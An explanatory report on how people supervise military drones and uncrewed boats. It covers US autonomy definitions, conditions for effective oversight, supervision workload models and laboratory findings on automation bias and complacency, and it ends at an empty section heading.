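# Autonomous drones and ships under human supervision: how they are operated and how well the oversight works

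## What "autonomous" and "supervised" mean in military use

Armed forces use uncrewed aircraft, boats and ships to keep watch, carry supplies and attack. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Manufacturers, officials and journalists call many of these machines autonomous. They use the word for very different abilities, such as holding a boat's course without a helmsman or finding and striking a target that no person picked out. People also steer most of these machines, watch them or approve their actions, and how much those people control is a separate question from how much the software can do.

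### Autonomy belongs to a function

An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence journal, traces much of the confusion to people using one word for three things: the command relationship between person and machine, how complex the machine is, and what kind of decision it automates. The three vary independently. A landmine is a very simple weapon that explodes without anyone's approval, while a ship with a sophisticated navigation computer may still require a person to decide on every shot.

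It is clearer to speak of autonomy in a specific function, meaning a system's ability to carry out that function without a person directing it. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), takes this approach and groups the functions into mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability (working with other machines) and health management (keeping track of the machine's own faults).

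A navy might station a patrol boat with nobody aboard, known as an uncrewed surface vessel (USV), outside a harbour and equip it with radar, cameras and a machine gun. A small crew ashore watches the camera feed and sends orders over a radio and satellite connection called the command link. Operating the boat involves navigating, avoiding collisions, detecting and classifying nearby vessels, selecting targets and firing the gun. The navy can assign each of these functions to software or to a person, independently of the others.

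Three arrangements recur. In teleoperation a person elsewhere steers the vehicle directly over the link. With a human in the loop, as CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) put it for diplomats in Geneva, the machine does part of a task, then stops and waits for a person to act before it continues. With a human on the loop the machine does not wait; a person watches and can stop it. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, another Washington institute.) "Out of the loop" means that no person either approves or watches. On the patrol boat the first three look like this:

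| Function | A person does it | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | The operator steers with a joystick | Software proposes a new route and keeps to the old one until the operator accepts | The boat follows its own route; the operator can take the helm |
| Collision avoidance | The operator sees a ferry on camera and turns | Software recommends a turn and waits | The boat turns; the operator can cancel |
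| Sensing | The operator watches video and names each vessel | Software suggests a label; the operator confirms it | Software labels vessels; the operator corrects mistakes |
| Target selection | The operator picks out a vessel | Software proposes a target; the operator accepts or refuses | Software designates a target; the operator can strike it off |
| Weapon release | The operator aims and fires | The gun stays locked until the operator approves | The gun fires after a countdown unless the operator stops it |

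A boat in service will combine different levels of human control. It might navigate and avoid collisions with a human on the loop, select targets with a human in the loop, and leave firing entirely to a person.

The effect of losing the command link also depends on the type of human control. A teleoperated boat is left with no one steering it. A function that waits for human approval stops, which is desirable for a gun but dangerous for collision avoidance when a ferry is ahead. A function that runs under human supervision continues, but the supervisor can no longer stop it, so the human goes from being on the loop to out of the loop without any change to the software.

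A NASA review from 1965 already divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. *The End of the Loop* (2026), by the US Army lawyer DiNapoli, argues that the US military should now drop this vocabulary, partly because the label depends on where one draws the loop. In DiNapoli's example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for driving the car but on the loop for keeping speed and distance. Similarly, an officer who orders a patrol boat to cover a sector until dawn is in the loop for the patrol and perhaps on the loop for every turn the boat makes. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, has gone further and counted a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. Always naming the function with the label removes much of this ambiguity. For example, an operator might be in the loop for weapon release and on the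 loop for navigation.

### The definitions in US Directive 3000.09

In 2012, the US Department of Defense issued what was then the world's only policy on autonomous weapons. It replaced that policy in January 2023 with the current text, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House ordered another update, which had not appeared by early December.

Under the directive's glossary, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

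In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot, and steer the weapon over the last stretch (terminal guidance). The operator must still choose which targets to engage. "Fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that makes it likely that the missile's seeker will find only the targets they chose.

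The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not on technical sophistication. They can therefore classify the patrol boat in ways the everyday word would not suggest. A boat that sails by itself for a month is a semi-autonomous weapon system if its operator chooses every target. A boat that a sailor steers by joystick the whole way is an autonomous one if its gun picks out and shoots at approaching craft. Without the gun, the boat would fall outside the directive even if it sailed itself, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms.

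The hard cases concern what counts as a "specific target group". A particular flotilla of enemy vessels counts, but a general class, such as any vessel of a given model, does not. So an operator may send a semi-autonomous weapon against the four fast boats now leaving a certain jetty, but not against fast boats in general. The rule is less clear if the four boats scatter before the weapon arrives. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a legal commentary from July 2026, raises the same problem with a drone swarm and a tank formation that breaks up in the 20 minutes after reconnaissance aircraft find it. The Pentagon has not made clear whether the swarm may then find and attack the tanks one by one.

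The Congressional Research Service equates the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" category with having a human "in the loop", "operator-supervised" with a human "on the loop", and "autonomous" with a human "out of the loop". The match is rough because many homing missiles can't be called back after launch, so the human is in the loop when the target is selected but not during the flight.

The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the text, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the omission was deliberate. Senior officers have often assumed that the directive requires a human in the loop. In April 2021, under the older version, the four-star general Mike Murray described a requirement for a human in any lethal decision against a person as "well within our current policies." CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old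 Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that no such requirement existed.

The Pentagon does require a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment well before the weapon fires. Horowitz's example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has mounted on ships since 1980 to shoot down missiles and aircraft. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. The commander exercises judgment in authorising the gun's use, and the operator does so in switching it to automatic mode, after which the gun engages targets by itself.

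Horowitz and DiNapoli both want the Pentagon to stop describing human control with phrases like "in the loop." Horowitz objects that the phrase implies continuous supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles do not have. DiNapoli worries that a person may be in the loop and contribute nothing.

### What makes oversight effective

Human Rights Watch's 2012 definitions, which DiNapoli quotes, count a weapon as human-in-the-loop if it delivers force only on a human command. They set no standard for the quality of that command, so a weapon would qualify even if its operator pressed the fire button whenever a red light came on. Judging real arrangements requires a test of what the operator can actually accomplish.

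In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk. They argue that a person must meet four conditions to do this.

The overseer needs **power to intervene** ("causal power" in the paper), meaning that some available action must make a real difference. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and so is the patrol boat's cancel command while an enemy is jamming the link.

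The second condition is **knowledge of the situation**, or epistemic access. The overseer has to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. This knowledge only has to be sufficient for the purpose, but people can lack it even when the controls work. On the US destroyer *John S. McCain* in August 2017, steering control passed by accident from the helm to another console on the bridge. The crew became confused about who had it, and the ship turned into the path of a tanker in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died in the collision.

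**Self-control** means being in a fit state to make a decision and follow through on it. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. They count a reflexive slap at a stop button as a real decision, so having to act quickly does not by itself remove self-control. Very short deadlines weaken oversight mostly by limiting the supervisor's knowledge and power.

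Lastly, the overseer needs **fitting intentions**, meaning that they want to do the job properly. Conflicting duties undermine this more often than malice does. For example, an officer who must both stop mistaken attacks and keep up the rate of strikes has a reason to approve doubtful ones.

Two habits of mind weaken these conditions. The first is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over one's own judgment or other evidence. For example, the patrol boat's operator might see fishing nets on the camera and still accept the software's "hostile" label.

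Complacency is checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. For example, after two hundred correct labels, an operator may stop opening the camera view. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to turn to other work when a system performs well, so more reliable software can make supervisors less attentive. Psychologists have measured both habits in laboratory experiments.

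Sterz and colleagues derive the four conditions from argument, not measurement. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of each condition is enough in a given setting. They define moral responsibility as meeting the first three conditions, so a person who lacks the power or the knowledge to prevent a mistake is not morally responsible for it, even if official documents name that person as responsible. This is hard to reconcile with any policy that secures accountability by naming a responsible human.

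Later researchers have applied the conditions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of computer scientists and psychologists to oversee software that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Overseeing grading software is very different from overseeing a weapon, but the same calculation of time per decision applies.

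### A gap in two directions

Measured against these conditions, the usual labels mislead in two ways.

Some machines described as autonomous still depend heavily on people. CSIS describes drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats as dependent on a continuous link to an operator "despite the marketing noise". That is more plausible for most current systems than for all of them, since CSIS calls Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous in the same paper. A typical strike by one first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, takes three to six people: the pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Sometimes the software could do more than its users allow. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive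 said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on each target. Just Security concludes that forces reportedly run a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

The opposite error is to assume that human approval provides more control than it does. The US Army's C-RAM gun detects, tracks and shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. A human operator certifies each target, but the time allowed is so short that it "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to", according to a former operator. DiNapoli doubts that this approval puts the operator in the loop. Such a brief check may be tolerable when the target is a shell, which has nobody aboard, but it would be much harder to defend on the patrol boat, where the radar contact may be a crewed fishing boat.

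The same system can be wrongly described as both autonomous and supervised. Three people may steer a boat that its maker calls autonomous, while a fourth approves its targets after looking at a blurred image for a few seconds. Planners who believe the boat is autonomous expect too much of its software and budget for too few people, while lawyers and commanders who believe it is supervised rely on a human check that provides little protection.

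### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Models of supervision calculate how many vehicles one person can handle, a number known as fan-out, from how long each vehicle can run alone and how long each problem takes to fix. Analysts can use them to show that a staffing plan is impossible, but the results depend on how accurate those times are. Laboratory experiments can establish causes, because researchers change one thing, such as the reliability of the software, and compare what people do. However, the experiments are less realistic than military operations because the danger is simulated and the participants are often not soldiers.

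Trials at sea and in the air expose real machinery to weather and radio trouble, but their organisers choose the scenario and often have a product or programme to promote. Deployments show what commanders entrust to software when they must answer for the result, though only as far as they disclose it. Battlefield reporting is the best source on jamming and improvisation, but it is the hardest to check because both sides have reasons to exaggerate or conceal. National directives and treaty drafts set out what governments require of a supervisor. The other evidence can be judged against these requirements, but the documents do not prove that anyone meets them.

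Official investigators have access to logs and witnesses that nobody else sees. Because they investigate disasters, their reports cannot show how often oversight succeeds, and their findings depend on what they examine. In its first report on the *McCain* collision, the Navy blamed the crew's complacency, over-confidence and failure to follow procedure. The National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency, also examined the touch-screen steering system and found that its design had made the crew's errors more likely.

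## How much time and attention a supervisor has: the models

Uncrewed aircraft still normally have a crew of at least one person per machine. Under US civil rules, one person may not fly, command or act as visual observer for more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for managing teams of aircraft, says that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA reported the same minimum for military drones in 2019. Armed forces would like one person to supervise many vehicles. Simple arithmetic can show where such a plan fails, because the planner has to state how long each vehicle runs well alone, how quickly a threat arrives and how many of the software's mistakes a person will catch.

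### How many vehicles one person can supervise

The basic formula comes from robotics. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, asked how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. This is the robot's neglect time (NT). Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to bring the robot back up to standard, including the time to work out what is wrong. A robot that needs IT minutes of help after every NT minutes alone takes up a fraction IT / (NT + IT) of the person's time. Fan-out, the number of robots that would fill all of that time, is the inverse:

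FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a patrol boat sails well on its own for 10 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 2 minutes of help, perhaps to find a way past a group of fishing vessels. The fan-out, or number of boats one supervisor can handle, is 10/2 + 1 = 6. While the supervisor helps one boat, the other five sail without help. A teleoperated boat has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is close to 1.

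The operator could handle six boats only if no two needed attention at the same time, and would then be busy for the whole watch. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By that rule, the operator should have four boats, which would take up 67 percent of the time, because a fifth would raise that to 83 percent.

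Cummings and Mitchell's own contribution was to count the time that a vehicle in trouble spends waiting (WT). It may wait because the operator is busy with another vehicle, or because the operator has not noticed the problem. They add both waits to the denominator:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If fog drifts over the harbour and several boats need help at once, the operator has to deal with them one after another. With the same 10 and 2 minutes as before, the waits build up quickly:

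| Boats needing help at once | Longest wait | Average wait | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 4.3 |
| 3 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 3.5 |
| 4 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 3.0 |
| 6 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.4 |

The revised formula is conservative because it counts the time a boat spends waiting as time the operator spends on it, even though the operator is working on another boat. That is reasonable if the waiting boat is in danger or creating it. If the boat can safely stop and drift, the original formula is more accurate.

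To see how much waiting matters, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Most were officers or cadets and most had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service. Each person used one of four scheduling aids: a text table, a graphical timeline, a timeline with recommendations, or a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

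When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waits into the formula, the predicted number of vehicles fell by 36 to 67 percent in the busier sessions. The drop was 36 percent with the software that fired by itself, so a high level of automation reduced the problem but did not remove it. Trouble that the operator had not noticed caused 63 percent of the waiting in the quieter sessions and 72 percent in the busier ones. Operators who received recommendations struggled most. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked aircraft that needed them.

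The experiment had only three people per aid, which is too few to rank the aids reliably. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so its waiting times in seconds do not apply to a real mission. The more useful result is that a planner who allows only for queues will probably leave out most of the delay.

### How many seconds are left to decide

Fan-out describes an average over a whole watch, but an attack can be over in less time than one interaction. For a single threat the calculation is a time budget:

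Time left to act = detection distance / closing speed − link delay − recognition time − decision time

A boat approaching at 35 knots covers 18 metres per second. If the patrol boat's sensors first detect it at 1 kilometre, it arrives in about 55 seconds. Naval Technology, a trade publication, gives about a minute for a speedboat covering the same distance at 30 knots.

The delays assumed here would vary with the equipment and the crew. If sending the video to the operator and the order back takes 2 seconds in total, recognising that the contact is a fast boat on an attacking course and not a police launch takes 20, and deciding takes 15, then 18 seconds remain. If the gun has to stop the boat at least 200 metres away, the boat reaches that distance 11 seconds sooner, which leaves 7 seconds.

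The operator's time to decide depends heavily on detection distance. A boat detected at 500 metres arrives in 28 seconds, less than the 37 seconds of deductions, so the operator cannot finish deciding before it arrives. A boat detected at 2 kilometres takes 111 seconds. Each extra kilometre of warning adds about 55 seconds, while halving the link delay saves only one second. A navy that wants its operators to have real control over the gun may therefore gain more from a better radar mast than from a faster satellite link.

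The time budget also shows why one fan-out number cannot cover every function. An operator who spends two minutes helping one boat past the fishing fleet cannot look at another boat's gun during that time, and two minutes is more than twice the entire budget. The same person might supervise four boats for navigation but only one for weapon release.

If the supervisor runs out of time to check a vessel, a gun with a human in the loop, which needs approval to fire, does not fire, and an attacker gets through. A gun with a human on the loop, which fires unless someone stops it, shoots at the unchecked vessel. A commander who expects fast attacks therefore has a strong reason to prefer a human on the loop, as in the Phalanx gun's automatic mode.

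### What an approval step filters out

Even a reviewer with enough time will miss some errors. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones but also rejects 5 percent of the 900 correct ones. The reviewer then approves 50 wrong targets and 855 correct ones, which reduces the share of wrong targets from 10 percent to 5.5 percent.

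The next table holds the rate of mistaken rejections at 5 percent and varies the other two numbers. Each cell shows the share of approved targets that are wrong.

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Reviewer catches 20% of errors | Catches 50% | Catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 8.6% | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 26.5% | 18.4% | 8.3% |

The approved list is worse with a very good reviewer and poor software (8.3 percent wrong) than with a poor reviewer and very good software (1.7 percent wrong). Rejecting 5 percent of all proposals at random leaves the list still 10 percent wrong, because it removes good and wrong proposals at the same rate. Review improves the list only if the reviewer rejects wrong proposals at a higher rate than good ones. The catch rate of one half is not too pessimistic, since experts in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching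 videos, caught 44 percent of planted errors and rejected 10 percent of correct outputs.

The catch rate also depends on workload. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output in high-stakes fields, states that for proper review, the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer's available time. If a sound check of one target takes five minutes, a reviewer can check 96 in an eight-hour shift. With a thousand proposed targets, the reviewer would have about 29 seconds for each.

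Overload is hard to detect from inside the organisation. Suppose the number of proposals doubles to 2,000, of which 200 are wrong, and the hurried reviewer's catch rate drops from 50 to 25 percent. The reviewer still catches 50 errors, as before, but now misses 150 instead of 50. A commander who judges the review by the errors it catches would see no change. Somebody has to investigate what happened after the approved strikes to find the errors the reviewer missed.

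Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how much evidence they demand before they object. A reviewer who demands less evidence will reject more wrong targets, but also more good ones. To reject more wrong targets and fewer good ones, the reviewer needs better information or more time.

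People also shift this threshold without meaning to. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 29 publications on visual search and found that people are much more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. If wrong proposals have the same effect on a reviewer, better software will make the reviewer less effective. Suppose the share of wrong proposals falls from 10 to 2 percent and the catch rate slips from 50 to 30 percent. The share of errors on the approved list then falls from 5.5 to 1.5 percent, but nearly all of that improvement comes from the software. The reviewer now stops 6 errors per thousand proposals and may reject up to 49 good targets. Each of those six errors could be a boat full of civilians, but many commanders would still question whether the check was worth keeping.

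### What the formulas leave out

Cummings and Mitchell's formula assumes identical vehicles that work independently. Boats that guard a harbour together are not independent, because when one breaks down the others have to cover its sector. They also face an enemy who will try to make several of them need help at once, which happens only by chance in the table above. Jamming can affect every boat at the same time, and an attacker can send a decoy to occupy the operator before the real attack.

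Neglect time also varies. Olsen and Goodrich note that it shrinks as obstacles become denser, so a figure from open water does not apply in a harbour. It also depends on trust, since people who distrust a robot step in sooner than they need to. A manufacturer can even lengthen it by slowing the robot down, because a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, although it does less work. So a claim that one person can run ten boats means little without a stated task and standard of performance.

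Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, consider a single fan-out number for all settings impractical. To test the effect of changes in swarm size, they ran two studies in which 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated swarms and named the colour of a drone that vanished. Accuracy dropped when the swarm suddenly grew by eight or more drones, and people tended to report a higher workload when it shrank slightly than when it had been the smaller size all along. The task was artificial, but real fleets change size as vehicles fail or arrive, and the formulas have no term for these changes.

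Fan-out also assumes that the operator attends to vehicles one at a time. A commander who gives a single order to a whole swarm partly avoids that limit. *GURU* cites a field study in which one person supervised 100 robots, with a workload that repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. A swarm commander controls where the group goes and what it is for, but knows little about what any one robot is doing.

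Finally, all three calculations treat the operator's performance as constant. A planner who buys more reliable boats will enter a longer neglect time but leave the interaction time, recognition time and catch rate unchanged. According to an old argument, these get worse as the automation improves.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about chemical plants and other process industries. It begins with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates everything possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argues that the automation itself makes people bad at both jobs.

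Taking over requires skill that fades without practice. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After months of only watching, the expert may perform like the novice. Yet people usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, and the work then demands more skill than usual.

The operator also needs time to build a current picture of the situation. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The patrol boat's operator has at most 55 seconds to build that picture when called by an alarm.

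Bainbridge, citing experiments from 1950, writes that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The operator also has what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task", which is to judge a computer that engineers installed because it makes decisions better than people do. The computer may process more information, more quickly, than anyone can follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

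The effect on fan-out could be large. Suppose better software doubles the boat's neglect time from 10 to 20 minutes. If the operator still needs 2 minutes to sort out each problem, fan-out rises from 6 to 11. But if only the hard problems remain, and an operator who is out of practice needs 5 minutes for each, fan-out falls to 20/5 + 1 = 5, and each boat takes slightly more of the operator's time than it did before the upgrade.

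Bainbridge did not measure how large these effects are, and they need not all occur together. The half-hour limit applies to people who have almost nothing to do, not to someone supervising four demanding boats. Bainbridge accepts that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, and concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the variability of human behaviour, which designers tend to see as a defect, is an asset that most of their remedies depend on. For example, an operator who departs from the checklist may notice that a boat labelled "hostile" is towing a swimmer.

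### Interfaces, alerts and limits set in advance

Better displays can shorten both interaction time and recognition time. *FleetScape* (2026) describes how drone supervisors often have to piece together separate camera feeds, status panels and flat maps, and mentally turn each view to match the drone's heading. Its designers instead present the fleet on a mixed-reality sandtable, a model that lets the operator see the whole scene at once. If a better display cut the patrol boat's interaction time from 2 minutes to 1, fan-out would rise from 6 to 11 with no change to the boat. But a display can also draw attention away from the vehicles, as it did for the people who became absorbed in Cummings and Mitchell's scheduling recommendations.

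Alerts draw attention to problems that nobody has noticed. Bainbridge thought them essential for rare events, but warned that too many flashing lights confuse people and asked who would notice when the alarm system itself failed. An alarm responds only to faults that the software can detect, so it will sound if the boat loses an engine but not if the software labels a fishing boat as hostile with high confidence. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", which is difficult for software that recognises objects.

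Organisations can also protect the supervisor's attention and skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. Users of these programs get so many approval requests that they stop reading them closely. The paper recommends pausing at important steps, rotating supervisors and regularly practising the underlying skill. Each of these takes staff time. Two operators who relieve each other every half hour would stay within Bainbridge's limit on attention, but supervising four boats would then take two people instead of one.

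None of these measures gives the operator much more than 55 seconds. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the plant. In a weapon, the automatic response would have to include the decision to fire. People can still control that decision by setting its limits beforehand. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes a similar change in aviation, where autopilots turned pilots from direct operators into people who set boundaries. It defines meaningful human control partly as the ability to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes". A commander who sets limits the day before has far more time to choose than an operator watching a boat approach.

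For the patrol boat, the commander might allow the gun to fire by itself only inside a closed zone at the harbour mouth, until dawn, and at craft heading inward at more than 25 knots. The commander has time to consult the fishing schedule, warn local sailors and ask a lawyer. The limits also reduce the number of mistakes the software can make. Suppose that 40 civilian craft pass the harbour each night, that 2 of them stray into the closed zone, and that the software mistakes 1 percent of civilian craft for attackers. With no human reviewer, a gun free to fire anywhere would fire on a civilian vessel by mistake about every two and a half nights on average, while a gun confined to the zone would do so about once in 50 nights. The true rate could be higher, because vessels that stray into a closed zone at night may be lost or in distress and behave in ways the software misreads.

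The three kinds of limit differ in reliability. A time limit requires only a clock. An area limit requires the boat to know its position, and an enemy can interfere with that by jamming satellite navigation. A limit on target type relies on the same recognition software whose mistakes the commander is trying to guard against. Speed is easier to measure than hostile intent, but a rescue boat may also exceed 25 knots.

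Limits set in advance are therefore only as reliable as the forecast they are based on, and someone still has to notice when that forecast is no longer accurate. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks and changes the system or how people use it. An officer who reads a week of the boat's recorded contacts might find that rescue launches cross the zone most nights, and move the zone's boundary before the gun fires at one.

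## Laboratory experiments on people supervising automated systems

Even with well-chosen limits, someone has to notice when the software is wrong. Psychologists have measured how often people notice. In most of their experiments, volunteers do a task with an automated aid, and researchers make the aid fail at chosen moments and count how many failures the volunteers catch. Some groups accepted fewer than one in ten wrong recommendations, while others gave up their own answer about two times in three when a machine contradicted them. Much of this difference seems to depend on how easily people could check the aid and what else they had to do at the time.

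### Errors of omission and commission

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999, using 80 students and a basic flight simulator. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what is almost certainly the same experiment.

Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch a map and a set of gauges, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes, and that the map and gauges were always right. There were 100 events over about 67 minutes. The aid did not announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

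An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid did not announce it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). An error of commission is following a wrong instruction when other evidence contradicts it. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 percent), although the correct readings were on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

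They did this even though they underestimated the aid. On average they guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Students who thought it missed more events made fewer errors, and those who said they had left the monitoring to the aid made more. These correlations come from a questionnaire given after the task, so some students may have answered in ways that explained their mistakes.

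Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits, although the students with the aid did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it. Their remaining mistakes were concentrated where the aid failed. A navy could reasonably install such an aid on its patrol boats to improve average performance, but it should not then count the operator as an independent check on the aid.

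Training and experience do not remove the problem. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the field in 2010 and found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention, as the joystick did in Skitka's simulator. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with electronic displays, and the pilots made both kinds of error too. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" indications they had expected but that never appeared, which gives investigators a reason to check a crew's account against the recorded data.

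### Boredom on long watches

Skitka's students were busy throughout, but the supervisor of a reliable system may have very little to do, which is the situation Bainbridge worried about. In a 2013 experiment, Cummings and colleagues had people supervise several simulated uncrewed vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and on average participants were distracted for almost half of the time.

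Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. The second-best scored only 1 percent below the best by regularly switching attention back to the vehicles for long enough to help when needed. That strategy works if problems can wait a few minutes, but a fast boat that arrives 55 seconds after the radar detects it would get through during most of the periods when the operator's attention was elsewhere.

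### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a military task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing.

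People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice in about 20 percent of cases. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a one-day introduction to AI might make an operator trust it more than no course would. But they measured people's existing background rather than assigning anyone to a course, so other differences between these people could explain the pattern.

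Changing an answer is also not automation bias in itself, because the advice was often right. Most participants had good reason to doubt their own answers and little to lose by taking advice. In five practice rounds without a time limit, they identified 2.65 aircraft correctly on average, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check the recommendation. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 12) and the civilians in 18 percent (15 to 21).

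This is some of the most encouraging evidence for armed forces, but it does not establish that military training explains the difference. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice aircraft right against 52 percent for the civilians. The statistical model adjusts for that, but its estimate is based on only 20 wrong switches by cadets. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the cause. They also tested only errors of commission, so nobody knows whether cadets are better than civilians at noticing what an aid fails to report.

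Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good automated advice, is the opposite of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the US cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They report that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44 and 45 percent of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. Their data do not support this conclusion well. They count 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, AI advice in 44 percent of them). The count therefore seems to include cadets who were right the first time and kept their answer when the AI agreed with them, which is not aversion.

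### Simulated drone strikes

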